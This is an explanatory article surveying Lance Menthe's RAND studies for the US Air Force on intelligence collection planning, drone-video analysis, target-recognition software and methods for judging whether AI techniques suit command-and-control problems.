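# Lance Menthe on AI and automation in military intelligence and command

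## Lance Menthe, RAND and how Air Force intelligence works

Lance Menthe is a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, and has co-written studies for the US Air Force since 2008. Many of them deal with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting information with sensors and turning it into something a commander can use. Others deal with command and control (C2), which is how commanders plan operations, assign forces and adjust as events unfold. The later studies in both fields cover which tasks software can do and where it falls short.

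As of July 2026, RAND's *Lance Menthe* page listed 29 titles from 2008 to 2025, several of which are volumes or summaries of a single study. The earliest concern ISR planning. Reports on drone video followed in 2012 and 2013, a report on training target-recognition software in 2020, a study of machine learning in C2 in 2021, three volumes on the limits of AI for warfighters in 2024, and *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. A fair amount of the work has little to do with AI, including reports Menthe co-wrote on where to base the F-35 fighter and on the programme to build the Sentinel, a land-based nuclear missile.

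Machine learning is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. An expert system is an older form of AI that reasons from rules and facts people wrote.

### Whose views the reports contain

The ISR studies come from RAND Project AIR FORCE, a division of RAND that serves as the Air Force's federally funded research and development centre for studies and analyses. Such a centre is an outside organisation that the government pays to do research. By 2008 the division had advised Air Force leaders for 60 years, according to RAND. The division works in four programmes (strategy and doctrine, force modernisation and employment, personnel and training, and resource management) and also takes on urgent requests from the Air Force, according to RAND's *Annual Report 2007*.

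A sponsor of this kind helps shape the research question. In the project behind *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence* (Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021), Air Force headquarters wanted to know what two remotely piloted aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper, were worth to operations in US Central Command's region, and how many were enough. After a first round of interviews, the researchers decided that the Air Force had no consistent way to value any of its airborne ISR, and they set out to design one with guidance from the sponsoring office. Peer reviewers and Air Force specialists reviewed a draft dated September 2017. RAND published the report in 2021, with the finest detail of one part kept in a classified appendix.

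RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors, and the change of question suggests that the researchers had some freedom to disagree with the client. Still, the client picked the subject, and the public text can come out years after the research.

Co-authorship also makes it hard to tell which ideas are Menthe's. Menthe was third of nine authors on the 2021 report and last of six on one of the 2008 studies. Only a short report on a simulation, which Menthe wrote with Jeffrey Sullivan, comes close to being one person's work. The findings are joint, and crediting a particular sentence to Menthe would be guesswork unless a source does so.

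### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a commander wants to protect American forces from chemical weapons and needs to know whether an adversary is moving any out of a suspected storage site. This example is adapted from *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* (Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren, 2007), which summarizes the work that the 2008 studies built on.

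Staff first write the worry up as a priority intelligence requirement, then break that into "essential elements of information", the specific facts that would settle the matter, such as whether lorries left the site overnight. A collection manager then merges the request with others from the air, land and maritime forces into one prioritised list. There are never enough aircraft and satellites to meet every request.

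The next step is to choose a sensor. A radar that picks out moving vehicles can monitor traffic around the site, while electro-optical and infrared cameras can identify the movement of the weapons themselves. C2 of these sensors takes place at an air and space operations center, the headquarters through which the air commander plans, tasks and monitors assigned forces. Planners there turn the sensor choices into flights and enter them in a daily air tasking order. Tingstad and colleagues found that planners have to concentrate intensely on roughly the next 72 hours and have little time to look back.

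Raw data from an aircraft's sensors is of no use to a commander until it has been through processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). Analysts do this work in the Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS), a worldwide network of sites. Processing, which is typically automatic, converts the data into a format people can use. In exploitation, analysts extract the useful information, such as three lorries heading north at 02:40. Dissemination delivers that information to whoever needs it. AF DCGS analysts mostly work in near-real time, while the National Air and Space Intelligence Center and the intelligence agencies do slower forensic study. According to RAND, drone video took up the largest share of the network's resources by 2012.

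The commander now decides, and the answer feeds into the next round of requests. A failure at any step can spoil the result. Cloud may hide the site, or the sensor may be wrong for the target. There may be too few analysts on shift, or nobody may have told them why the commander cares about lorries.

### What to give up when a new target appears

The prioritised list works tolerably for targets that don't move, but badly for a terrorist who is exposed for a few minutes or a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel while every sensor is in use elsewhere. Somebody then has to decide immediately whether to pull an aircraft off its planned task.

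A ranking contains too little information for that decision. An officer can see that the storage site ranks fourth and a bridge survey ninth, but not how much more the site matters, or whether the commander would give up the fourth item to keep the seventh, eighth and ninth. *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren, 2007) proposed writing down the reasoning that the list leaves out. Each collection would support an operational task (observe suspected storage sites), each task an operational objective (monitor activity involving weapons of mass destruction), and each operational objective a strategic one (protect US forces). Every objective and task would also have a relative utility, a number for how much it matters.

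Importance alone is still a poor guide, because some collections will probably fail. Rhodes and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the chance of success, given such things as weather and enemy concealment, so that planners could assign sensors by expected utility:

*expected utility = probability of a successful collection × utility of the information*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the planned look at the storage site has a utility of 10, but cloud cuts the chance of success to 0.3, so its expected utility is 3. A launcher then appears nearby, with a utility of 6 and a 0.8 chance of a good image, for an expected utility of 4.8. An officer who went by expected utility would move the sensor to the launcher, even though going by importance would mean leaving it on the storage site. But if the detour also means missing a second planned collection with an expected utility of 2.5,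 the total loss is 5.5, which is more than 4.8, so the sensor should stay where it is. A ranked list can't support this last comparison, because positions on a list can't be meaningfully added.

The utilities are still somebody's judgement, and adding them assumes that the value of each collection doesn't depend on the others, which is often untrue in intelligence. Tingstad and colleagues point out that the flight that finds the key building usually succeeds because of many earlier flights that found nothing dramatic. So the scores are best used to make a trade visible and open to argument, which is still much more than the list offers.

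Menthe contributed the following year to *Methodology for Improving the Planning, Execution, and Assessment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Operations* (Lingel et al., 2008), which applied the approach to planning for air operations centers in the Pacific. One of the main software tools for managing collections let operators tag a collection with the requirement it served, but did not record in detail how the collection would help satisfy it. Few written links connected the commander's priorities to individual collections, so it was hard to tell what the campaign would lose if a planned collection were dropped. Other divisions of the operations center already used a strategies-to-tasks framework to nominate targets for attack. Lingel's team wanted the intelligence staff to share that framework instead of using a separate one with its own objectives, and suggested a web application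 to keep it up to date.

### Simulating the plan

A collection plan that looks efficient on paper can still leave every suitable aircraft an hour away when a mobile launcher appears. The 2008 recommendations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised them, therefore included a suite of models that would let planners test their collection plans in a simulated battle with time-sensitive targets.

In *A RAND Analysis Tool for Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, Menthe and Sullivan (2008) described the Collections Operations Model, a simulation suited to questions of this sort. RAND calls it a "stochastic, agent-based simulation". Agent-based means that the program represents each player separately, with its own rules, and the outcome emerges from the players' interaction in real time. Stochastic means that chance affects events, such as whether a sensor detects a target on a given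 pass. Because a single run shows only one possible outcome, analysts repeat the simulation many times to see the spread of results.

The model runs inside an existing environment, the System Effectiveness Analysis Simulation, and covers communications and C2 as well as sensors, because a sensor may spot the launcher in time but the order to act may arrive too late. RAND says the model can help with questions about force mix, system effectiveness, concepts of operations, and basing and logistics. An analyst could replace one large aircraft with three small ones, or move a base closer, while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible in real operations. But the results depend on the rules that the modellers gave the agents, including their guesses about how an enemy behaves.

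### Measuring what the information was worth

The remaining 2008 recommendation was to assess each day's operations from end to end and judge them by whether ISR had met the commander's objectives. Confirming that the camera photographed the storage site, for example, would not show whether the photograph helped to protect anybody.

Progress was slow. In a 2017 article for an Air Force journal, Haugh and Leonard complained that methods for ISR strategy had not kept pace with the money spent on aircraft and analysts since 2001. At about the same time, Tingstad and colleagues judged that several of the problems from the 2008 study still applied. Assessments mostly counted effort, such as hours of surveillance. Demand rose whatever the results. Units receiving support said either "ISR was great, we want more" or "ISR was terrible, we need more". Counting effort can also do harm. If many aircraft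 fly over a region with the wrong sensor, headquarters may conclude that the region is already getting plenty and send better-suited aircraft elsewhere.

Their alternative was a comparison of costs and benefits, tied to a specific decision about resources. It has four questions:

- How relevant was the information to the person making the operational decision?
- Was that person able to make a decision with it?
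- What functions did the ISR resources perform?
- What resources did those functions use up?

The paper offers a simple relevance scale that analysts could fill in after a mission. Information rates "none" if the analysts already had it and had confirmed it, "low" if they had it without confirmation, "medium" if it is new but lacks a critical detail such as an exact location, and "high" if it is new and complete. An image confirming an earlier report that the storage site is empty would rate low, even if it allowed the commander to call off a strike. The question about decisions is meant to catch such cases, and the authors insist that good support for a decision not to act must count as a benefit.

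Nobody can observe the quality of a decision directly, so for the second question the authors sorted airborne ISR into four broad roles and suggested indirect indicators for each.

| Role | Example indicators of benefit |
|---|---|
| Preparing knowledge of the environment | Signs of potential change identified; how often sensors revisit an area compared with the preferred rate |
| Targeting | Objects confirmed as valid targets or ruled out; average time to regain track of a high-value target |
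| Warning | Share of significant signs checked within the time required; important changes missed |
| Support to operations | Friendly actions against the adversary compared with adversary actions against friendly forces |

On the cost side, they divided the roles into five levels of increasing detail. At the most detailed level, an analyst can say yes or no to whether an aircraft did its job, which is not possible for something as broad as "targeting".

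The indicators are weaker evidence than they may appear in the table. Casualties can fall because of ISR or because the fighting has moved elsewhere, and nobody can count the roadside bombs that a convoy avoided without knowing they were there. The authors acknowledge this and recommend comparing similar operations with and without ISR support. Where there is too little data, they use simulation. In one illustration, they put the sponsor's original question of how many aircraft are enough into measurable terms by simulating strikes on a high-value individual with one, two or three remotely piloted aircraft, in clear weather and under cloud. They tracked how accurately the force located the target and accounted for civilians.

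These assessments depend on records that the Air Force did not keep well. The paper recommended automatic checks for misspellings and contradictions in the main mission database, direct transmission of data from aircraft to storage, and searchable labels on what the sensors collect. It also recommended letting busy analysts rate information from drop-down menus instead of writing comments. In 2017, few if any Air Force ISR organisations had enough trained analysts to run the assessments, and the analysts they had still spent time on chores that computers did routinely in other industries, such as moving data from one format to another.

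## Analysing drone video with people and machines

When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, the Air Force had only a handful of aircraft there that could send back motion imagery (video from the air). By 2012 it had hundreds, and the video threatened to overwhelm the analysts of the AF DCGS. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), lead author Menthe and four RAND colleagues asked how the network could keep up, and looked for answers in two industries that had worked with video for decades, closed-circuit television (CCTV) and reality television.

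### The sum that gave 117,000 analysts

The Air Force measured its demand for video in combat air patrols. A patrol is round-the-clock coverage of one region or mission by several aircraft flying in turn. A Predator or Reaper patrol could need up to 192 people, including pilots, mechanics and 30 analysts who worked only on the video. The official crew had seven seats at any one time, and the 30 allowed for shifts, leave and illness.

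Each of these drones had a single narrow camera, so one patrol produced one "spot" of video. New wide-area sensors broke that link. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began to fit to Reapers in 2011, filmed several square kilometres at two frames a second and could supply ten or more separate views, each roughly as wide as an ordinary drone camera's. A planned successor, ARGUS, could supply 65. If each view counts as a spot, the Air Force's projections had the total rising from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. The report did the multiplication:

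*30 analysts per spot × 3,900 spots = 117,000 analysts*

The whole active-duty Air Force had about 332,300 people, so video alone would have taken a third of them.

RAND called this a fictitious "scare number". It is based on the assumption that a view cut from a wide-area image needs the same crew as an ordinary drone camera, though the Air Force had not yet decided how to staff those views. On that assumption, a single ARGUS patrol would need 1,950 video analysts. The figure was also based on crews of seven, when sites usually ran crews of three or four. Using the smaller crews roughly halves the total, but half is still more than 58,000 people, and RAND sensibly concluded that the Air Force could not keep giving every stream its own crew.

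Air Force leaders used similar figures. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR*, an official named James compared the network's roughly 6,000 analysts with a need for over 100,000 by about 2015, and added that "we're not going to do that because we don't have those people". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) reprinted RAND's growth charts alongside a 2010 warning from the Air Force's former ISR chief, David Deptula, about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data".

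The Air Force never built a video workforce of that size, but analysts remained under pressure. In *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) found that analysts were still often doing routine tasks, which left them unable to do larger strategic analyses.

### How many screens one person can watch

An obvious way to use fewer analysts is to give each one more screens, as CCTV firms do. RAND found surprisingly little rigorous research on how this affects analysts' performance, and relied mainly on British experiments from the early 1970s. The Home Office had introduced cameras to monitor prison grounds after a series of escapes from maximum-security wings. Tickner, Poulton and colleagues tested how well a guard could watch several pictures at once.

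They staged footage of prisoners doing ordinary things, such as maintenance work, and mixed in suspicious incidents at random. A prisoner might run, or stop to pay undue attention to an outside wall. The observers knew about some kinds of incident in advance but not all, and pressed a button whenever they thought they saw a suspicious incident.

| Screens per observer | Incidents detected |
|---|---|
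| 1 | All |
| 4 or 9 | 83–84% |
| 16 | 64% or less |

False alarms also rose by 50 to 300 per cent with multiple screens, depending on the circumstances and the observer's temperament. People tended to miss brief incidents and those at the edge of the bank of screens. Nobody explained why nine screens were no worse than four. In one part of the experiments, the detection rate fell from 71 per cent in the first hour to 62 per cent in the second, but shortening the watch to half an hour brought no measurable gain.

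Tickner's team concluded that a person who must not miss anything should watch only one picture. RAND agreed for video that supports troops in contact with an enemy, and defended the Air Force's rule that an analyst must keep "eyes on" each live stream. An analyst watching four screens would miss about one incident in six, and one watching sixteen would miss more than one in three.

But the same figures support watching several streams at once when the alternative is to leave some unwatched. Suppose nine streams have equally many incidents and only one analyst is free. Watching one stream perfectly catches a ninth of the incidents, while watching all nine catches about five-sixths. So the experiments give a reason to avoid spreading attention over urgent missions, but not over video that nobody would otherwise see. RAND partly allowed for this, suggesting that where time was not critical,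 the drone's sensor operator and the supported unit's own analysts, who receive the same pictures, might together do the watching.

Prison cameras are also a poor model for a drone's camera. They are fixed, close to their subjects and pointed at the same places every day, and several may cover one spot from different angles. A drone's camera moves, looks down from thousands of feet and often films somewhere new. The Air Force therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how many vehicles an analyst would miss over Baghdad. The finding that people detect less when their attention is divided is more likely to apply to drone video. It is consistent with a 1996 survey of operators in 20 British town-centre camera systems, who preferred to monitor between one and four screens and used larger banks of screens for an overview.

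### What television crews do differently

RAND expected some readers to find it inappropriate to compare military operations with light entertainment. It replied that it was comparing only process and management, and that the purposes were very different. It added in a footnote that nobody had ever raised this concern about comparisons with sportscasting, which is also entertainment. The press enjoyed the idea, as in Defense One's *What can UAV analysts learn from 'Jersey Shore'?* (2012).

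The choice of reality television was practical. A programme set in a shared house runs a dozen or more cameras day and night for weeks, with a small crew and a tight budget, and tries to catch events that nobody planned. The researchers interviewed people in the industry and watched a crew at work.

In a television control room, all the pictures appear together on one wall, and every desk faces it. The director stands at the front, notices when something in one picture calls for another camera, and sends that camera by radio. Intelligence staff call using one sensor's information to direct another "cross-cueing". The nearest Air Force equivalent to the director, the supervisor of an imagery crew, had much less authority to do it. The television professionals were astonished that the Air Force did not use this layout, and RAND made it the first of four recommendations. RAND said the wall should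 also show anything else with a known location, such as radar detections and the positions of friendly forces.

The second recommendation was a single searchable database for the whole network. Television staff write notes on events as they happen, and software attaches these to the footage so that editors can find a scene later without rewatching everything. The Air Force generally shared only finished reports outside the network, and these mostly describe things that happened. An analyst who wanted to confirm that no vehicle had visited a building for a month would need the video itself. Some sites had already improvised. One in Kansas used a TiVo, a household video recorder, to replay the live feed 20 to 30 seconds late so that a colleague could check what an analyst had just called out.

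Communication was the third subject. Analysts commonly used a dozen text chat rooms at once, whereas television crews talk over headsets and keep their eyes on the pictures. But it is easier to lose track of who is addressing whom in speech. RAND therefore proposed headsets that turn an analyst's speech into chat text, a standard vocabulary for chat, and one point of contact for each military unit a crew supports.

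These ideas come from television, where staff often watch four pictures at a time because they can repair omissions later, in editing. They also know the cast, have at least a loose script, and have put a microphone on everybody, whereas an analyst watching a street may know none of the people in it. The comparison is most useful for ideas about how to arrange a room and record what people see. It is much weaker as evidence that analysts would then understand more of what they watch.

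### Crews for an area instead of an aircraft

RAND's fourth and most ambitious recommendation was to create "area-centric" crews, each responsible for all the live video from one area. The Air Force assigned analysts by aircraft, so two crews might watch neighbouring streets without either knowing what the other had seen. Under the proposal, work that could wait would go to an analytical pool, and crews could borrow people from that pool when they got busy.

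An operations supervisor would act as the director, looking for chances to cross-cue and asking for aircraft to be moved. Under this supervisor, imagery analysts would watch the video, a tactical communicator would handle all contact with one supported unit, and a multisource analyst would bring in relevant material from the pool. A second supervisor would manage shifts and the pool itself. If there was too much video, the operations supervisor would decide which streams needed live viewing and which the pool could review later, mostly in fast-forward.

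The report illustrates the idea with a day in an invented urban operation, which draws loosely on events near Baghdad in 2006. Troops set up a patrol base and clear two roads of bombs while a Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone, uses radar to look for vehicles crossing a river. Counting both supervisors, the crew changes as follows:

| Time | What happens | Crew size |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | One Reaper begins watching the area | 5 |
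| 04:00 | Global Hawk begins radar surveillance of the river | 6 |
| 06:00–07:00 | Troops establish the base, with a risk of ambush | 7 |
| 10:00 | A second Reaper, with Gorgon Stare, covers the first road | 8 |
| 12:00 | The second road clearance begins | 10 |
| 13:00–14:00 | A patrol investigates a vehicle near the river | 12 |
| 16:00 | Global Hawk leaves | 9 |
| 16:30–17:30 | Troops respond to mortar fire | 14 at the peak |
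| 18:00 | Both roads are clear | 5 |

At 13:00 the radar picks up an unexpected vehicle, and the ground commander sends a patrol. The first Reaper leaves the base to follow the patrol, and the second Reaper's narrow camera takes over at the base. The same analysts keep watching the base, although the picture now comes from a different aircraft. Under the old system, a different crew would have taken over when the aircraft changed.

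The response to the mortar attack uses the other parts of the plan. The operations supervisor tells the multisource analyst to search recent Gorgon Stare recordings for the flash of the launcher. Another analyst joins the search, and they find the source. Two patrols then approach it from opposite directions, each assigned an imagery analyst and a communicator from the pool.

On these figures the crew averages about seven people over the day, half its peak. This doesn't halve the staff needed, because everyone who joins at 16:30 must already be on shift in the pool. The benefit therefore depends on people in the pool having useful work that they can drop at short notice. The scenario also included more sensors than the real operation had, and assumed enough bandwidth to send the full wide-area image to the analysts, which was not yet feasible. The scenario explains the design but doesn't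 test it, and RAND recommended an exercise as the next step. RAND expected only modest effects at first, because most sites still handled a few streams from widely separated places.

### What software could take over

Even with new crew structures, people still have to watch video in which very little happens. In 2012, RAND considered automatic target recognition the more promising way to cut that work, but not yet ready. This software detects and labels objects of military interest in sensor data. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) examined what video analysts needed, identified software that might help, and assessed how close it was to practical use. Menthe was the third of five authors.

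Their definition of MIPE covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The software might detect, identify and track an object such as a vehicle. It might also recognise an activity, or work out how several people and vehicles relate to one another, in live or archived video. Their main recommendation, a fairly modest one, was to use software to draw analysts' attention to significant frames and leave the analysts to judge what they see.

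Background subtraction was one technique that the authors thought the Air Force could use soon. The program keeps an estimate of what a scene looks like when nothing is moving, then compares each new frame with it. In a simple version, it marks a point as changed when:

*|brightness in the new frame − brightness in the background| > threshold*

The method detects change but doesn't identify what changed, so a cluster of changed points may be a lorry, a shadow or a tree in the wind. Lowering the threshold picks up fainter objects but gives more false alarms. With video from an aircraft, the program must also line up successive frames before comparing them, or the aircraft's motion will make the whole scene seem to change. A lorry that stays parked for long enough can become part of the background. Even so, a program that correctly discards hours of empty road saves an analyst a lot of time.

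Cordova and colleagues also wanted standard test plans, with agreed measures and "truthed" data, meaning footage labelled with what is really there. Suppose a test video contains 1,000 vehicles and a program raises 1,200 alarms, of which 900 are correct. It has found 90 per cent of the vehicles, and 75 per cent of its alarms are right. Calculating either figure requires the labels. The researchers in the prison experiments could report detection rates because they had staged the incidents and knew how many there were.

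Shared test footage also makes it possible to compare products, because one company's score of 90 per cent on a clear desert road may be a worse result than another's 80 per cent in a crowded town. The report recommends concentrating on specific targets and environments for a similar reason, since a program may be dependable for one combination of target and environment but useless for another.

### Training on artificial images

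Machine-learning software needs labelled images for both training and testing, and training typically takes many more. Images of a rival's military vehicles are hard to get because Americans rarely have the chance to photograph them. RAND's *Operationally Relevant Artificial Training for Machine Learning*, a 2020 report that Menthe co-wrote, explored whether developers could instead train object-detection software on realistic, high-resolution artificial images.

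Computer-generated training images come with exact labels, because the program that draws a tank also sets its position. A developer can also vary the angle, light and surroundings at will. However, software trained on these images may learn features that real photographs lack.

Later research on the method has had uneven results. Eker (2024) describes a detector trained on simulated images of 15 types of military vehicle. Earlier versions classified some types with up to 85 per cent accuracy but never correctly identified others. An average over all 15 would have hidden those failures, which matter a great deal if one of the unrecognised types is an air-defence launcher. Eker points to differences between real and synthetic images in content, texture and environmental conditions.

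Image generators, which produce pictures from learned patterns instead of a 3D model, have not removed the difficulty. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who trained image classifiers either on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion or on relevant real pictures from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The classifiers trained on real pictures did consistently better. The review advises armed forces to add synthetic images to their training data only with great caution and expert supervision. The experiment did not involve drone video, so it is indirect evidence about military use, but it suggests trying to find more real pictures first.

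Training a model on real pictures can also fail if they cover too few conditions. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that worked well in perfect conditions but failed in a new context. This is distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

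Since RAND's early reports, video recognition has moved from the laboratory into military use. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video, including to detect people and vehicles. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many kinds of sensor, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Adoption on this scale is evidence that commanders find such systems useful, but it doesn't show how often the software misses a vehicle in bad weather. RAND's research has also broadened from video to combining several kinds of information, which the Air Force calls sense-making. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) examines the data, technologies, processes and policies that the Air Force would need for this work over the next decade.

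## Matching AI methods to command decisions

Assigning sensors to targets is one of many planning jobs in C2. By 2019, programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and the Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND where such methods might help commanders. In response, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) developed a method for judging whether a given AI system suits a given C2 problem. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* describes the method and applies it to three cases. Menthe was second of nine authors. The team presented its results to the Air Force in March 2020, before large language models were widely used, and none of the ten AI systems it rated was a large language model.

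Menthe had earlier worked on *Command and Control of Joint Air Operations in the Pacific* (2018), a RAND report on methods for comparing alternative C2 concepts.

### Why chess is a poor guide

An analyst using the method first rates the problem from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent) on ten characteristics that make problems hard. The study compares chess with the work of an officer aboard an Airborne Warning and Control System aircraft, who chooses radar modes and directions to detect, track and identify other aircraft.

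| What makes the problem hard | Chess | Managing the radar aircraft's sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Little time to respond | 3 | 3 |
| Changing conditions that make past lessons out of date | 0 | 3 |
| Very many possible situations and actions | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of splitting the problem into parts | 3 | 2 |
| Little data for training and testing | 0 | 2 |
| Noise and clutter | 0 | 3 |
| Actions with unpredictable results | 0 | 1 |
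| Unclear goals | 0 | 1 |
| Missing information | 0 | 2 |
| High stakes | 0 | 3 |

Seven characteristics are absent from chess (the study's text gives the number as six, but its ratings show seven). The board is fully visible, the rules never change, and a program can play any number of games against itself. For the radar officer, all but two are present to a moderate or large extent. Weather and enemy jamming degrade the signal, the rules of engagement may change from day to day, and a mistake can kill people.

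The pattern was the same across ten games and ten C2 processes. Only 30 per cent of the ratings for games were above zero, compared with 93 per cent for C2. The C2 figures are less reliable because only one officer rated each process, while two researchers rated each game. But the gap remains when borderline scores are excluded, with 28 per cent of ratings for games and 70 per cent for C2 at 2 or more. A program's success at a game is therefore weak evidence that it could help in an operations center.

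### What experts wanted from the software

The next step is to rate the AI system, again from 0 to 4, on eight capabilities:

- **Computational efficiency:** how slowly its need for time and memory grows with the size of the problem.
- **Data efficiency:** how little training data it needs.
- **Soundness:** whether it gives only valid answers.
- **Optimality:** how close its answers come to the best possible one.
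- **Robustness:** whether it gives reasonable outputs, or fails gracefully, in unanticipated conditions.
- **Learning:** whether it improves with training or experience.
- **Explainability:** whether an expert can understand why it gave an answer.
- **Assuredness:** whether an expert can establish that it works as intended.

Soundness and robustness are easy to confuse. A planner is sound if it always produces a workable schedule from correct data. The same planner isn't robust if it returns a plausible but impossible schedule when somebody mistypes an aircraft's fuel load.

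The team rated ten systems. The four that learn from data or experience all scored 0 for assuredness. The six that don't learn averaged 3.3, and they also did much better on data efficiency and soundness.

There was no agreed list of the capabilities needed for each characteristic that makes a problem difficult, so the researchers asked a panel of AI experts. They invited 60 people, of whom 49 took part in the first round, 38 in the second and 25 in the last. The experts rated the importance of every capability for every characteristic, 80 pairs in all, on a scale from 1 to 9. After seeing and discussing each other's answers, they rated the pairs again.

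The panel's median ratings put 36 pairs in the "extremely important" band. Robustness ranked highest overall and was in that band for nine of the ten characteristics. Optimality ranked lowest and was in it only for high stakes. Several experts pointed out that nobody can say which plan is best when goals are unclear or much of the information is missing.

Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't choose the panel at random and that most members worked in military settings, so the results apply best to military AI. The number of pairs on which the panel disagreed fell from eight to three, but about half the participants had dropped out by then, which may explain some of the new consensus. The ratings hardly changed between rounds, so the dropouts are less likely to have affected the ranking.

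Military research had different priorities. The team collected 241 metrics from 30 programmes announced between 2014 and 2020 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Among the metrics for an algorithm's performance, 44 per cent measured soundness and 18 per cent optimality, the two capabilities that the panel ranked lowest. Only 10 per cent measured robustness. The authors suggest that academic AI has a tradition of comparing systems by accuracy, and that researchers usually show that something works in limited conditions before they try it in many. That order is sensible, but it means a programme can meet its targets without anyone learning how the software handles unexpected conditions.

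### Turning the ratings into a score

The method combines the ratings into a single number:

*suitability = sum over the 36 important pairs of (problem rating × capability rating)*

Chess, for example, rates 3 for time pressure. Alpha-beta pruning, the older way of programming a chess computer, looks ahead through possible moves and skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. It rates 4 for soundness, and multiplying the two ratings adds 12 to its score for chess, which totals 85. AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, is the stronger player but scores only 33. It rates 0 for data efficiency, robustness, explainability and assuredness.

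The paper calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive" and replies that the method is for real-world AI, not games. That is a fair reply for C2, since a commander may have to justify a plan. But the example also shows that the score doesn't measure how well a system does its job. Because the method adds everything up, several strengths can outweigh a failing that ought to rule a system out. A planner that often gave impossible orders could still get a respectable total if it were fast and easy to explain.

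The ratings are more useful as a checklist for analysts to find the gap in a promising system before anyone pays to build it. Walsh and colleagues list further limits: the ratings are expert judgements, all 36 pairs count equally, and a problem's ratings may change with the situation, for instance when a commander loses the initiative.

### Planning a day of air attacks

An air operations center produces a daily master air attack plan, which assigns aircraft to missions. At the time of the study, two shifts of planners worked on each plan for 24 hours, mostly by hand. The first case compared two ways of automating the job, neither of which uses machine learning. A greedy rule schedules missions in order of importance until the aircraft run out. A mixed-integer program represents the whole problem as equations, and a commercial solver searches for the combination of missions with the highest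 total value.

A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose a commander has four aircraft. Mission A is worth 10 points and needs all four, while missions B and C are worth 9 points each and need two aircraft each. The greedy rule picks A and has nothing left, so its plan is worth 10. Flying B and C would be worth 18. The mixed-integer program would find that plan by solving:

*maximise 10a + 9b + 9c, subject to 4a + 2b + 2c ≤ 4*

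Here *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 if the mission flies and 0 if it doesn't.

The full test had 50 possible missions, 20 aircraft of five types at eight bases, and four tankers. Plans had to account for fuel and time on the ground between flights.

| | Greedy rule | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best possible plan | Within 17% after two seconds | Within 2% after ten hours |
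| Missions scheduled | 31 | 32 |
| Missions refuelled per tanker flight | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Suitability score | 199 | 176 |

The mixed-integer program overtook the greedy rule after ten minutes. It scheduled only one more mission, but it chose a more valuable combination and timed missions in the same area so they could share a tanker. In 100 smaller problems with ten missions each, it found the best plan every time, while the greedy rule found it in 46.

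The greedy rule has a higher suitability score than the mixed-integer program because it gains 24 points for computational efficiency and 8 for explainability, and loses only 9 for optimality. But planners have 24 hours to write the original plan, and the mixed-integer program, though slower, has the better result after ten minutes. It therefore looks like the better choice for that plan, despite its lower score. The greedy rule is more useful when the situation changes during the day and planners need a new schedule immediately.

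Walsh and colleagues also proposed a hybrid, in which the solver starts from the greedy rule's plan and improves it for as long as time allows. They gave it a score of 200, but its one-point lead isn't meaningful, because the greedy rule would have scored 202 if they had rated it 2 for optimality instead of 1. The timings are a much better reason to favor the hybrid, since planners would have a usable schedule within seconds and could wait for a better one if they had time. However, the study gives no timings for the hybrid itself.

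The model was also simpler than a real campaign. Every aircraft was available all day, refuelling took no time, and the value of each mission was known in advance. However, the model was easy to extend. When the researchers added a penalty for building a mission from aircraft at different bases, the average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4 with no loss of total value. Using fewer bases might help if communications were poor.

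### Learning to aim a sensor in StarCraft II

Every C2 process in the study involved noise and missing information, and the panel thought that each calls for both robustness and learning. Robustness and learning are hard to combine. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, can need a lot of training when its signals are noisy. The second case tested whether advice from a hand-designed program would help.

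In the researchers' modified version of the strategy video game StarCraft II, a learning program had to position an aircraft so that its sensor could correctly label two ground units, one friendly and one hostile. In the noisy version, the sensor was right only half the time at a distance of five pixels or more and became more accurate as the aircraft got closer.

The adviser had a table of the sensor's error rates at each distance. For each possible move, it predicted what the sensor would report and how far that report would reduce the uncertainty about the target. It measured uncertainty as entropy:

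*entropy = −Σ p ln p*

where *p* is the probability of each label. If friend and foe are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one of them is 90 per cent likely, it falls to 0.33. The adviser recommended the move with the largest expected reduction, and the learning program could follow the recommendation or choose another move.

The score counted consecutive correct labels, up to 10 for each target, so a score above 10 was possible only by tracking both.

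| | Perfect sensor | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | Near 20 after about 50 hours | Below 10 after 200 hours |
| Learning with the adviser | Near 20 after about 50 hours | Above 10, with slower learning |

The hours refer to time in the game. With a perfect sensor, the adviser made no real difference, but with a noisy one, the program learned to watch both targets only when it had advice.

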